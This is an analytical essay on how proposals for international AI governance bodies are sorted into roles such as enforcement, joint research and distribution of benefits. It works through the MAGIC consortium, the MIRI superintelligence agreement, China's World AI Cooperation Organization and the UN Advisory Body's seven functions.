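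If Villalobos and Maas update their survey, they will need a way to classify framework conventions, which are still attracting interest. Their own *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024) examines the prospects for such a convention. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, proposes one with the aim of making AI "beneficial, safe and inclusive". That aim alone could lead a reader to assign the proposal to at least two roles.

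Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a "multilateral AI governance initiative" that combines functions in a single organization. Its precedents are the IPCC, the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes, and Interpol's "red notices", which ask police around the world to find a wanted person. In Gutierrez's version, the notice would warn governments and others about a dangerous AI system. Maas and Villalobos remark that the proposal draws on several models, but they list it only under enforcement. They also cite the red notice as a precedent for emergency response.

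Gutierrez's later commentary, *Coordination, Cooperation, Urgency* (2024), gives such an organization the objectives of identifying large-scale harms that many countries share, coordinating responses to them, and enforcing what countries agree. The responses could range from voluntary standards to compulsory rules. The organization could also certify or deputize national institutions and private parties to enforce the rules on its behalf. Identifying harms resembles scientific work or early warning, and Maas and Villalobos list certification under coordination. Enforcement is still a reasonable main label because Gutierrez wants the organization itself to have that power. The arbitration board in his earlier version is harder to classify because Maas and Villalobos leave out bodies that settle disputes.

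Simon Chesterman's proposed International Artificial Intelligence Agency would enforce limits on autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control and on AI systems that people might be unable to control or contain. As Maas and Villalobos describe it, the agency would also write safety standards, develop ways to identify who was responsible for "rogue" AI, share information about such systems, and give early notice of emergencies. These functions include coordination, enforcement and emergency response.

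The original paper adds a fourth role. Chesterman (2021) wants the agency to copy the IAEA's bargain, which offered countries access to civilian technology in return for restraint and assured the nuclear powers that they would keep their military advantage for the time being. For AI, the bargain would reconcile the interests of leading countries such as the United States and China with the more immediate needs of others. Distributing benefits is therefore part of the design, because it gives weaker countries a reason to join.

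Enforcement is the best single label for Chesterman's agency. Chesterman considers a body like ICANN, a panel like the IPCC and an informal organization that could grow stronger later, and finds that such proposals lack "normative teeth" and don't aim to include every country. But the agency's tasks also include early notification, so someone who looked only under emergency response in the review would miss it. The review suggested the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents as a new precedent for AI. Chesterman had cited that convention two years earlier, in a footnote about treaties that followed the Chernobyl disaster, just before discussing what an AI agency could learn from the IAEA, though the footnote doesn't quite apply the convention to AI.

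Chesterman still supports the idea. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (July 2026), he and Hall called UN meetings in Geneva a chance to begin building a global agency.

### One author with three bodies, one body with two roles

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman come up under three roles because they propose three separate institutions. Their article *The AI power paradox* calls for at least three "regimes", each with its own mandate, tools and participants. One would be a scientific body that advises governments, another an agreement between the United States and China to limit the spread of dangerous AI, and the third a Geotechnology Stability Board that deals with crises. Eurasia Group, a consultancy that Bremmer founded, also lists the scientific panel and the Board as separate bodies. Maas and Villalobos are right to split the proposal, because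 none of the three institutions needs to share an organization with the others.

The original essay describes two of the three differently. Maas and Villalobos include the arrangement between the United States and China among the confidence-building measures that "lack distinct institutions". But Bremmer and Suleyman want a third party to propose and police the arrangement's limits, and suggest applying arms-control monitoring methods to chips and data centers. The third party would presumably be an institution, and its work would be closer to verification than to confidence-building. The arrangement therefore belongs under enforcement, for a stronger reason than the review gives.

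The Board also fits the emergency response role better than the review's description suggests. It would pool expertise and resources to prevent, respond to and contain AI crises, but its power over dangerous open-source models still makes it a hybrid.

The precedents are a poor guide to these three institutions. Bremmer and Suleyman draw on the IPCC, arms control and the Financial Stability Board, but say all three regimes must be new in design. For example, technology companies would sign agreements on AI alongside governments, which a reader would not expect from any of the precedents.

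The Elders' proposal is the opposite case, one agency with two roles. They want countries to ask the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts treaties, to prepare a treaty creating an International AI Safety Agency. Maas and Villalobos discuss the agency's safety controls under enforcement and its sharing of benefits under distribution. This separation helps readers interested in either aim, but makes the connection between them harder to see. If the agency worked like the IAEA, access to the benefits might persuade poorer countries to accept the safety rules.

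Ho and colleagues' Advanced AI Governance Organization also has two entries, under coordination and enforcement. The agencies proposed by Chesterman and Gutierrez would each set standards and secure compliance too, but each has only one entry. Maas and Villalobos may have found the Governance Organization easier to divide because Ho and colleagues list its functions separately. A body with a single entry may therefore have several roles, and comparisons of the totals for each role need to allow for this.

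### Agreements without a body, and a body without global membership

Some proposals listed under enforcement would not create an organization. Shoker and others discuss an international code of conduct for how states use AI. Imbrie and Kania propose an "Open Skies on AI" agreement, named after the Open Skies Treaty. Maas and Villalobos include both as confidence-building measures.

The code of conduct fits especially poorly under enforcement. In his 2024 slides, Maas describes codes of conduct as non-enforceable and notes that their record is mixed, because many industry codes have been too narrow or attracted too few participants. Such a code seems closer to political norm-setting, which expressly includes informal standards. It belongs under enforcement only as support for separate, binding rules.

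Maas and Villalobos are also inconsistent about which agreements without a body they include. They set aside Dewey's "AI development convention", a treaty that would ban certain kinds of AI development or set strict safety rules for them. If the survey excludes that convention because it has no body, it should exclude a code of conduct too. The case for excluding the Open Skies proposal is less clear, because the original treaty has a consultative commission and an AI version might need one to settle questions about what members must disclose.

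Charlotte Stix's proposed EU AI Agency is clearly a body, but it would cover only one region, so it may not belong in a survey of international governance. Its work on gaps in AI policy would fit the coordination role reasonably well. Stix would also protect the agency from political pressure, for instance by giving it a mandate that doesn't coincide with election cycles.

Maas and Villalobos note that regional organizations can influence the rest of the world, citing the Brussels Effect. But in their introduction they treat that effect as part of unilateral regulation, not of building institutions, so an EU agency that mattered mainly in this way would be outside their main subject. A proposal with few members can still qualify. The arrangement between the United States and China would have only two, but it would directly bind the leading AI powers. The simplest remedy is to record membership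 separately from function, so that readers can leave out regional bodies if they are not relevant.

### The Multilateral AGI Consortium, sorted three ways

A proposal's role can also depend on whether a reader looks at its stated purpose, its powers or its precedents. The Multilateral AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is a good example because it has two published descriptions. Miotti proposed it in a short *Time* article, *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, which Maas and Villalobos quote. In October 2023, after their review had appeared, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) described it in more detail under a slightly different name.

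The consortium's overall purpose is to reduce existential risks from advanced AI. This is too broad to determine its role, because an inspectorate or an emergency body could have the same aim. But Hausenloy and colleagues also give it a narrower "core mandate" to build advanced AI as safely as possible rather than as soon as possible. Its researchers would begin with systems about as capable as existing ones and try to prove that they are safe. They would gradually make the systems more capable only after succeeding. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop and wait for new evidence. Judged by its stated purpose, the consortium is a joint research project, and Hausenloy and colleagues compare it with other proposed research institutions.

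Its powers suggest enforcement. Training an AI system with more than a set amount of computation would be illegal anywhere else. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 operations, based on the largest systems of 2023. The arrangement would work as follows:

1. Member states require companies that rent out computing power to block training runs above the limit.
2. Members verify that the others are enforcing it.
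3. They track advanced AI chips, for example through a "chip directory".
4. They restrict exports of chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out of the agreement or break it.

This proposal combines five of the six main enforcement mechanisms in the review: a moratorium, non-proliferation, export controls, verification and the tracking of key equipment. The sixth is licensing.

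However, the member states would hold most of these powers, not the consortium. The moratorium and the consortium might also have different members, because Hausenloy and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join the moratorium but would limit who takes part in the most advanced research, for security reasons. The proposal's classification therefore depends on whether a reader considers only the consortium, which is a research facility with a legal monopoly, or the whole arrangement, which is an enforcement regime that includes a research facility.

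The precedents suggest several different roles. Miotti's main precedent is CERN, which suggests joint research, but the article also compares limits on computing power with international controls on uranium. Hausenloy and colleagues mention CERN and ITER as examples of research concentrated in a single facility. Their conclusion cites three other precedents: the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer; the Manhattan Project, which kept its work secret; and a trade agreement on intellectual property, which they say has helped developing countries obtain medicines.

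| Basis for sorting | What it includes | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Building advanced AI as safely as possible | Joint research |
| Powers | A moratorium, verification, chip tracking and export controls | Enforcement |
| Precedents in the article | CERN and controls on uranium | Joint research and enforcement |
| Precedents in the paper's conclusion | The Montreal Protocol | Enforcement |
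| | The Manhattan Project | None, as it was not an international institution |
| | The trade agreement on intellectual property | Distribution of benefits |

Under the intellectual property agreement, members would share what the consortium produces. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific, such as medical breakthroughs from specialized AI systems, which would cost little to share once the researchers had checked their safety. Later, members would divide the economic gains from more general systems. Distribution is therefore a third function of the consortium, though neither Maas and Villalobos nor Maas's slides list the consortium under it.

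The review's choice of joint research follows the proposal's stated purpose. Maas's later slides, which cite the longer paper, add enforcement. The longer paper's extra detail may have prompted this addition but cannot fully explain it, because Miotti's article already included the moratorium, which the review mentions.

Each basis for sorting has a weakness. Authors often state purposes too generally to sort, and precedents may concern a single feature, such as the Manhattan Project's secrecy. Powers are the most useful basis for a government deciding whether to join, since they show what it would have to give up. The moratorium, for example, would affect every member, including those that sent no researchers to the laboratory. But many proposals are too vague to sort by powers. A sensible rule would be to sort by powers where the author specifies them and by stated purpose otherwise, and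 to treat precedents only as supporting evidence.

### The four hybrids that Maas and Villalobos suggest

Maas and Villalobos recognize that the roles they identify can overlap, and they suggest four combinations for further study. They give each only a sentence, so the advantages and difficulties below are partly inferred.

A "comprehensive scientific consortium" would assess what scientists know, do joint research and share the scientific benefits. Researchers with direct access to advanced systems could give an assessment panel data it might otherwise struggle to get from companies. But the consortium might have to judge its own research, which could weaken its independence. Having separate staff for research and assessment would help.

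A "full-spectrum consensus-building forum" would combine scientific assessment with political negotiation, and perhaps with emergency response. Its members could discuss a new risk as soon as its scientists had identified it. But the closer the scientists are to the negotiations, the harder it is to keep their findings free of politics. Whitfield's panel would have a mild form of this problem because it would give both scientific and policy advice. The UN has kept its scientific panel separate from its political dialogue.

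An "integrated regulator" would coordinate rules and also carry out monitoring and verification. Ho and colleagues' Governance Organization is the clearest example, and Gutierrez's initiative is close. Those who write the standards can learn from inspections which rules work. But states that would accept common standards may refuse to join if they must also accept inspectors.

A "centralized control institution" would combine non-proliferation and export controls with control over access to the technology, and possibly with monitoring. The agencies proposed by Chesterman and the Elders have some of these features. The prospect of access gives countries a reason to comply that controls alone do not, but controlling access also gives a few suppliers considerable power over everyone else.

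None of the four hybrids that Maas and Villalobos suggest combines joint research with enforcement, although they describe that combination within the joint research role. MAGIC and Dewey's proposed monopoly therefore don't fully match any of the four. Maas and Villalobos say that their list is incomplete, so the omission doesn't contradict their description of the role.

Maas and Villalobos also had to divide their seven roles into smaller parts to describe the hybrids clearly. The integrated regulator takes only monitoring and verification from the enforcement role, while the centralized control institution takes mainly non-proliferation and export controls.

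Hybrids may become more common if designers follow Maas, who recommends in his slides combining the best features of existing institutions. This could mean one institution with several functions and majority voting, or several institutions that coordinate closely. The first design would be hard to assign to a single role, while the second would be easier to classify if a survey counted each institution separately. Maas leaves open whether AI needs an institution with a dual mandate like the IAEA's.

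### Several labels, or functions instead of bodies

One remedy is to label a proposal with every function it serves. Chesterman's agency would then appear under coordination, enforcement, emergency response and distribution, and someone researching early warning would find it. This requires little change to the existing categories.

The main drawback of allowing several labels is that each becomes less informative. Almost any ambitious agency will do some research, promote some norms and share some information, so it could end up with nearly every label. Detailed proposals would also collect more labels than vague ones, even if the intended institutions were similar. A survey would need a threshold, such as requiring a proposal to give the body a specific task or power in each role. The Elders' agency would then keep both its labels if sharing benefits were one of its duties, but not if it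 were only a hope.

Giving each proposal one main label and allowing secondary ones would keep the overview simple, but someone would still have to make the hardest judgment, which is whether MAGIC is mainly a laboratory or mainly a ban.

The other remedy is to classify functions instead of bodies. Ho and colleagues do this in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* before they propose any institutions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* similarly has sections on five processes: building scientific consensus, standardization, auditing, verification and incentives. Such a scheme can accommodate both a code of conduct, which has no organization, and Whitfield's plan, which has three.

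Older institutions also suggest that it is better to classify functions than whole institutions. Microsoft's volume found that ICAO, the IAEA, the Financial Action Task Force and the Financial Stability Board all set standards or codes of conduct and help countries apply them consistently. Sorting these bodies into separate categories would hide these shared functions. If Carnegie Endowment (2024) is right to expect a regime complex of overlapping institutions, a map of functions would also be more useful than a search for the one right body.

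Sorting proposals by function lets readers compare research, restrictions or access across proposals, but it can hide how these parts depend on each other within a proposal. In MAGIC, the moratorium removes the competition that might otherwise push researchers to take risks. Chesterman's agency offers access to technology in return for accepting limits. Sorting by function also obscures who belongs to a proposed body and who controls it, which may decide whether governments accept it.

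Functions also have unclear boundaries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* treats auditing and verification as separate processes, while Ho and colleagues include audits in monitoring compliance. The supervisory assembly in Whitfield's plan has no obvious place in either scheme. Classifying functions instead of bodies therefore turns some of the disagreements into disagreements about where one function ends and another begins.

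A table with proposals as rows and functions as columns would avoid the worst drawbacks of both remedies. Each row would keep a proposal together, and each column would show which proposals share a function. Two more columns could record membership and whether the proposal would create a body. The main drawback is the labor, since sorting 49 proposals by Ho and colleagues' eight functions would require 392 judgments, and a second reader would double the work. Many cells would also have to be marked "not specified" because the proposals are vague, but these would still be useful for showing which questions each proposal leaves open.

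## How many proposals fall under each role

Maas and Villalobos give a total for their whole survey but not for each role, though they call enforcement proposals "particularly widespread and prevalent". The forum summary of *International AI Institutions* lists the proposals by role in a table. The figures below are a new count from that table and the text of the review. "Entries" is the number of lines in the table for each role. The next count leaves out four agreements that may have no body of their own. The last uses the proposals described in the text and counts each author or group once per role.

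| Role | Entries | Share of entries | Without the four agreements | Proposers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | 3 | 6% | 3 | 7 |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | 6 | 13% | 6 | 6 |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | 6 | 13% | 6 | 6 |
| Enforcement | 16 | 33% | 12 | 19 |
| Stabilization and emergency response | 2 | 4% | 2 | 2 |
| Joint research | 11 | 23% | 11 | 11 |
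| Distribution of benefits and access | 4 | 8% | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 48 | 100% | 44 | 56 |

Enforcement and joint research together have more than half of the 48 entries. There are only 47 distinct proposals, because Ho and colleagues' Advanced AI Governance Organization has two entries. The two largest roles would have 34% and 23% of the distinct proposals.

### How firm is the ranking?

The four agreements are a code of conduct for states, a group of confidence-building measures, "Open Skies for AI", and Bremmer and Suleyman's arrangement between the United States and China. Without them, enforcement has 12 of 44 entries (27%) and joint research has 11 (25%), so enforcement's lead shrinks from five entries to one. Leaving out all four is rather strict, since a third party would police the US-China arrangement. If that arrangement is kept, enforcement has 13 of 45 entries.

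Stricter counting could eliminate enforcement's lead. Dropping the four agreements and counting the Governance Organization only under coordination leaves enforcement and joint research tied at 11. Two more enforcement entries also lack a definite body. One is "NPT+", named after a treaty, and the other is a registry of advanced AI chips that, according to *International AI Institutions*, an international agency might organize. Without these two, enforcement falls to nine, behind joint research. But a count this strict should probably also exclude Stix's European research megaproject because it is regional, which would leave joint research with ten.

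Other counting choices widen enforcement's lead. One enforcement entry reads only "IAIA (multiple)", and three proposals in the review share those initials: Chesterman's International Artificial Intelligence Agency, Guest's International Agency for Artificial Intelligence, and the International Autonomous Incidents Agreement. Counting the two agencies separately adds one to the total. The Incidents Agreement should not add another, because it belongs with the confidence-building measures, which already have an entry. Separating the Elders' agency from PauseAI's adds one more, as does including the Future of Life Institute's call for agreements to limit the spread of high-risk AI, which is in the text but not in the table. These additions bring enforcement to 19 proposers.

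Giving proposals multiple labels would also raise enforcement's share, because the Multilateral AGI Consortium, Trager's certifying organization and Chowdhury's body all involve enforcement. Adding those three to the original table would give enforcement 19 of 51 entries, or 37%.

Reading the text alongside the table changes the counts for the smaller roles more. Scientific consensus-building has only three entries in the table, but one of them, the Intergovernmental Panel on AI, covers a plan by France and Canada and two by researchers. The text also describes the Global AI Observatory and Bremmer and Suleyman's scientific body, which are not in the forum table. Counted by proposers, this role moves from sixth place to third. Political norm-setting stays at six. It gains a "technology diplomacy" initiative proposed by Feijóo and others, a series of conferences that might lead to an international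 charter for AI, but loses one entry because two entries for governing language data come from a single plan. Distribution gains Stafford and Trager's bargain for sharing technology. Joint research stays at 11, but this is a minimum, since the review also mentions proposals for joint projects in fields such as climate and health without naming their authors.

The size of a role also depends on how broadly Maas and Villalobos define it. Enforcement includes inspections, treaties, registries and confidence-building. Nine of its entries are for agencies or packages that would monitor or control AI, three are for a treaty or registry, and four are the agreements already mentioned. Splitting enforcement into these three groups would make joint research the largest role, with 11 entries. If joint research were also split, into six general research projects, three concerned mainly with safety, and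 two monopolies, the nine monitoring and control entries would be the largest group.

Under most reasonable ways of counting, enforcement and joint research are the two largest roles, with enforcement usually ahead, and emergency response is the smallest. The exact percentages and the order of the other four roles are much less reliable.

The entries also differ in how much support they represent, and they are not all independent. Balwit's brief discussion of the chip registry counts as much as Trager and colleagues' detailed plan. Eight authors or groups account, wholly or partly, for 20 of the 48 entries. Ho and colleagues have five, and Kemp and colleagues have three. Without Ho and colleagues' paper, the table would have a third fewer entries for scientific consensus-building and a quarter fewer for distribution.

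### Why enforcement and joint research?

One possible explanation for the cluster is the comparison with nuclear technology, which already has an inspectorate, a treaty and a list of controlled exports. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz writes that nuclear models "appear dominant" in AI governance, particularly in proposals about global catastrophe and international security. She finds them prominent when the functions include verification, setting safety standards and monitoring compliance. But her evidence for their dominance includes Maas and Villalobos's review itself, along with another review of proposals by Boudreaux and others, so her statement isn't independent confirmation that the cluster exists.

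The entries moderately support the explanation. At least six of the 16 under enforcement have an explicit nuclear precedent: Nindler's agency, the "IAIA" entry, the Governance Organization, OpenAI's proposed authority, NPT+, and the Elders' version of the International AI Safety Agency. Without those six, enforcement would still have ten entries, about as many as joint research. Whitfield and Gutierrez cite other precedents. Maas and Villalobos mention no nuclear precedent for Turchin's control agency, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's watchdog, or Wilson's treaty.

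The nuclear comparison is also used to support roles other than enforcement. Dewey's research monopoly follows the Baruch Plan, and the Elders invoke the IAEA to support sharing AI's benefits. Hatz included "CERN" among her search terms for nuclear precedents. If the comparison is defined that broadly, it might help explain why many proposals fall under both enforcement and joint research, but not why more fall under enforcement.

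People may also choose a nuclear precedent because they already want strict controls, and the analogy then shapes their proposal. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield says the comparison is appealing because training frontier AI takes scarce, expensive and visible equipment. Each type of dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Someone who starts from that fact will look for institutions that control physical supplies, and the nuclear ones are the best known.

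That wish is common among people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, so the research community around the review may be another explanation. The Legal Priorities Project published the review, and a summary appeared on a forum of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on such risks. Reviewers in this community would know of PauseAI's agency, Dewey's monopoly and papers on controlling AGI. They would be less likely to come across a proposal about, say, AI and farm productivity, especially one in another language.

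Some evidence suggests that the review's list differs from what governments and international organizations emphasize. Guey and colleagues coded fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions, including the World AI Cooperation Organization that China was proposing. Six of them, from China, the UN, UNESCO, the African Union and the BRICS group of emerging economies, received the highest score for emphasis on closing the global divide in AI. In the review's table, only four of 48 entries are for distribution of benefits. The comparison is rough, since Guey and colleagues chose prominent cases to represent different political blocs, and emphasizing development is not the same as proposing a new body to distribute benefits. But it suggests that a survey built around official documents would have a different balance of roles.

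The community explanation also has limits, because the review includes several proposals with no obvious connection to catastrophic risk, such as Slusallek's open research center and the plan for language data. The reviewers also didn't favor enforcement by including their own work. Maas helped write the advice from Kemp and colleagues that accounts for three entries, and Villalobos co-wrote Trager's proposal, but none of these four entries is under enforcement.

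A third possible cause is the rule that a proposal must create a new institution, which lowers the count for norm-setting. The rule excludes few enforcement proposals, because no existing body inspected AI developers in 2023 and an author who wanted inspections usually had to propose a new one. Maas and Villalobos do not count the proposals they exclude, but quite possibly these include at least ten for norm-setting, enough to bring its total up to enforcement's 16.

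This cannot fully explain the difference either, because emergency response also lacked an international AI body in 2023 and still attracted only two proposals. Concern about catastrophic risk explains the difference better, since people who expect an AI disaster to be irreversible will put more effort into preventing it than into coordinating a response. That concern probably explains most of the demand for enforcement, while the nuclear comparison influences the form enforcement takes and the inclusion rule makes its share of proposals look larger. Testing this would require a search that covered other research communities and recorded proposals to use existing bodies.

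### Three later proposals

Sorting newer proposals shows whether the categories still work and whether authors still propose institutions for enforcement. The three sorted here are a trial and not a representative sample, so they cannot show how common each role has become.

Belfield proposes four institutions in a paper written in 2024 and released in 2025. One, domestic regulation, is outside the review's scope because each government would do it alone. The other three fit existing roles, though one fits several.

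The International AI Agency, which shares the abbreviation "IAIA" with other proposals, would have three tasks: developing safety standards, monitoring and inspecting frontier AI projects, and promoting research, access and shared benefits. These fall under coordination, enforcement and distribution, respectively. Enforcement is the best main label because of the inspections. Belfield contrasts the agency, which would monitor companies and their computing facilities, with Trager's organization, which would certify jurisdictions. Belfield also calls the difference a spectrum, so the review's line between coordination and enforcement falls in the middle of it.

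Under the plan, national AI safety institutes would first test new models and compare methods through their existing international network. Governments would then agree on safeguards at AI summits. The agency would monitor compliance and try out audits of data centers only after that. In its early stages, the plan looks more like coordination by existing bodies, which would not qualify under the review's inclusion rule.

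Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement falls under enforcement. It would bar countries from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their frontier AI regulation. It would begin with unique identifiers and a registry for chips, followed by random audits. The fourth institution, a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, falls under joint research. It would start with a pilot project, gradually absorb the remaining frontier projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries. Absorbing them would bring it closer to a monopoly like Dewey's, at least among the allies.

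Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt to the development of AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk that such systems would escape human control. The United States and China would lead an Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions. The agreement would work as follows:

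1. Training runs above 10^24 operations are illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
2. Governments locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Any group of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
3. States restrict research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors interview researchers, and whistleblowers can report violations.
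4. Members restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement.
5. Violators face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and members may eventually disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

Scher and colleagues argue that the restrictions on research are necessary because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If that trend continued for ten years, a system that once took 10^24 operations would take less than 10^20, far below the level that needs approval. A limit on computation alone would therefore become less effective every year.

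The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues is as clear a case of enforcement as any in the review. It uses all six main mechanisms that Maas and Villalobos list, and a gradual version would begin with the seventh, confidence-building measures. It also has minor elements of other roles. Members might get access to AI infrastructure as a reward, and one possible condition for lifting the halt is a cautious, globally monitored development project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

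China's World AI Cooperation Organization already has a founding agreement. Twenty-nine countries signed it in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Mchunu (2026), in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*, relays a statement by a Foreign Ministry spokesperson in November that China had ratified it and that the number of founding members had reached 38. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, describes six functions, which apply only to civilian AI:

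| Function in the agreement | Closest role |
|---|---|
| Matching supply and demand among members | Distribution of benefits |
| Cooperation to build members' AI capacity | Distribution of benefits |
| Aligning strategies, rules and technical standards, and building policy consensus | Coordination, with some political norm-setting |
| Scientific cooperation and open-source development | Joint research |
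| Promoting global AI governance in line with UN work | Political norm-setting |
| Cooperating with other international organizations | None in particular |

Distribution of benefits is the best main label for the organization, and coordination is the second best. The spokesperson said China would focus on practical cooperation and building capacity in developing countries, which agrees with Guey and colleagues' reading of the earlier plans. None of the six functions is inspection or enforcement. One of the organization's purposes is to address AI risks collectively, but that is so general that it could lead to almost any role.

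The signed agreement also fills some of the gaps that Guey and colleagues had found a month earlier. They gave the plan's formal structure one point out of five, on a scale that awards a point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The agreement provides for a Council and a Secretariat, annual contributions, and decisions by consensus or, if that fails, a two-thirds majority. What the organization will do is still less certain than how it will make decisions.

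A survey that sorted this organization by its name could easily credit it with powers that its members did not give it. *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), by the legal scholar Jianyun Huang in Völkerrechtsblog, argues for an organization with the same name but much stronger powers. It would set binding safety standards, monitor compliance, coordinate enforcement, and run a technology transfer fund and a shared pool of computing power. The main label for Huang's version would be coordination or enforcement.

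The two academic proposals follow the old pattern: of their four international institutions, three belong mainly under enforcement and one under joint research. This is weak evidence that authors in general still prefer these roles, because both papers, like many of the review's enforcement proposals, deal with frontier AI and its dangers. The pattern does not hold outside that literature. Since the review appeared, governments have agreed to the UN's scientific panel and China's organization, and neither is mainly for enforcement or joint research.

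## The UN advisory body's seven functions and a human rights group's re-sorting of them

The UN's scientific panel traces back to a list of functions that a group of outside experts drew up in late 2023. The Secretary-General convened the 39 experts from 33 countries that October, choosing them from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. Their terms of reference called for a report on the options by the end of the year and a second report by August 2024, which could recommend the functions, form and timetable of a new international agency for AI. The experts therefore had to work out what such an agency might do, while Maas and Villalobos drew their seven roles from other people's proposals.

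### How the Advisory Body made its list

The advisory body's members met in New York on December 7 and 8, 2023, according to a United Nations timeline, and released their interim report two weeks later. In a press release, the UN AI Advisory Body (2023) called its proposal for seven functions the central piece of the report.

To draw up the seven functions, the advisory body's members looked at what eleven existing institutions do, including the IAEA, the International Labour Organization and SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. They also used a survey of research on AI governance and checked for gaps in nine current initiatives, including the EU's AI Act and China's rules for AI services. In the United Nations interim report, they give no rule for deriving the seven functions from this material. They call the list a minimum and leave open whether one institution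 or a network should carry out the functions.

| Place | Function | An example of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (softest) | Assess where AI is heading and what it implies | Expert reports about every six months |
| 2 | Make national and regional governance efforts compatible and ground them in international norms | A global framework that all UN members endorse |
| 3 | Develop and harmonize standards, safety and risk management | A network of national AI safety institutes |
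| 4 | Facilitate the development and use of AI for economic and social benefit | Rules on liability and on testing systems across borders |
| 5 | Promote collaboration on talent, computing power and data | Shared datasets for researchers in poorer countries |
| 6 | Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response | Reporting like the World Health Organization's disease surveillance |
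| 7 (hardest) | Secure compliance and accountability | Reports by states, and perhaps binding rules |

The members arranged the functions in a pyramid by "institutional hardness", a term they do not define. In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024), the law professor David Kaye takes it to mean a scale from soft to hard law, with assessment at one end and compliance at the other. Kaye also notes that the members did not indicate which functions would be advisable at the time, so the order is not a ranking by priority.

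Kaye's reading suits the two ends of the list better than the middle. The pyramid seems to mix two kinds of hardness, how tightly states bind themselves and how large an institution the work requires. On the first scale, sharing computing power and data, the fifth function, should come before safety standards, because it would require money and equipment but few legal obligations, while safety standards can become compulsory. On the second scale, a shared research facility might belong at the top.

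The pyramid labels the sixth function only as "reporting and peer review", which is much milder than the emergency response in the text. The members also divided the functions unevenly into fifteen smaller tasks. The second function has four tasks, the fifth has one, and the third and fourth share a task on standards.

Kaye mainly objects to the reasons for the functions. The members start from the problem that a few companies and countries hold most of the power over AI, but the second and third functions are about making rules compatible. Kaye asks why a country with its own approach to data protection should fit its rules to another country's, other than to give multinational companies more predictability. One answer is that incompatible rules can also leave gaps that nobody polices. The members mention such gaps but don't explain how harmonization would reduce the concentration of power.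 Kaye was also surprised that they never mentioned the UN's human rights office.

### Seventeen precedents, with one main function each

In April 2024, the civil society groups Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law took up the human rights question in a draft study, *AI Global Governance*, by Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024). They point out that the Advisory Body had cited existing institutions as examples without examining how well they work or how they affect people's rights.

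The unit of counting in the study is the precedent, not the proposal. Sixteen of its 17 "governance mechanisms" already existed, and two of those dealt with AI. The seventeenth was a human rights advisory service for digital technology that the UN Secretary-General had proposed. Canales and colleagues gave each one a primary function:

| Primary function | What it means | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
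| Research development (2) | Producing and exchanging scientific knowledge | CERN, European Molecular Biology Laboratory |
| Access (1) | Making infrastructure, knowledge and skills available | Gavi |
| Risk monitoring (3) | Collecting information on risks to human rights | IPCC, Financial Stability Board, UK AI Safety Institute |
| Accountability (7) | Verifying that states or companies keep their commitments | IAEA, ICAO, Financial Action Task Force, OECD guidelines for multinational companies, UN human rights treaty committees, Universal Periodic Review, World Trade Organization dispute settlement |
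| Coordination (4) | Exchanging information among different groups to support decisions | High-level Political Forum on development goals, SWIFT, OECD AI Policy Observatory, the proposed advisory service |

The study included only mechanisms that the interim report or earlier academic papers mentioned. This rule does not fully explain the selection, because five of the eleven institutions the Advisory Body reviewed are missing. Canales and colleagues say that limited time and resources forced them to prioritize, and acknowledge that technical standards bodies deserve a place. The most surprising omission is the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers take part in decisions alongside governments. The Advisory Body had cited that structure as an inspiration, and participation is one of the study's main concerns. The study's total counts two UN committees as one mechanism.

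Canales and colleagues assessed the mechanisms with two sets of indicators. The substantive indicators concern the rights a mechanism helps or harms. The study lists fifteen from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as privacy, health and education, and adds the right to a healthy environment. The process indicators cover ten aspects of how a mechanism works, including its transparency, funding, independence and flexibility. They include whether people affected by a decision can appeal, and whether one or two countries supply most of the money. The researchers then looked for the feature behind each problem and turned it into advice for a future AI body.

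They found, for instance, that Gavi benefits the right to health and gives civil society a permanent board seat, but gives the people who receive the vaccines no direct voice. They therefore recommend that a body providing access to AI let its beneficiaries take part in running it. They advise against using the Financial Action Task Force as a model at all. Banks that apply its rules sometimes refuse to serve customers or regions they consider risky, which hurts vulnerable people and civil society organizations and leaves them no means of redress.

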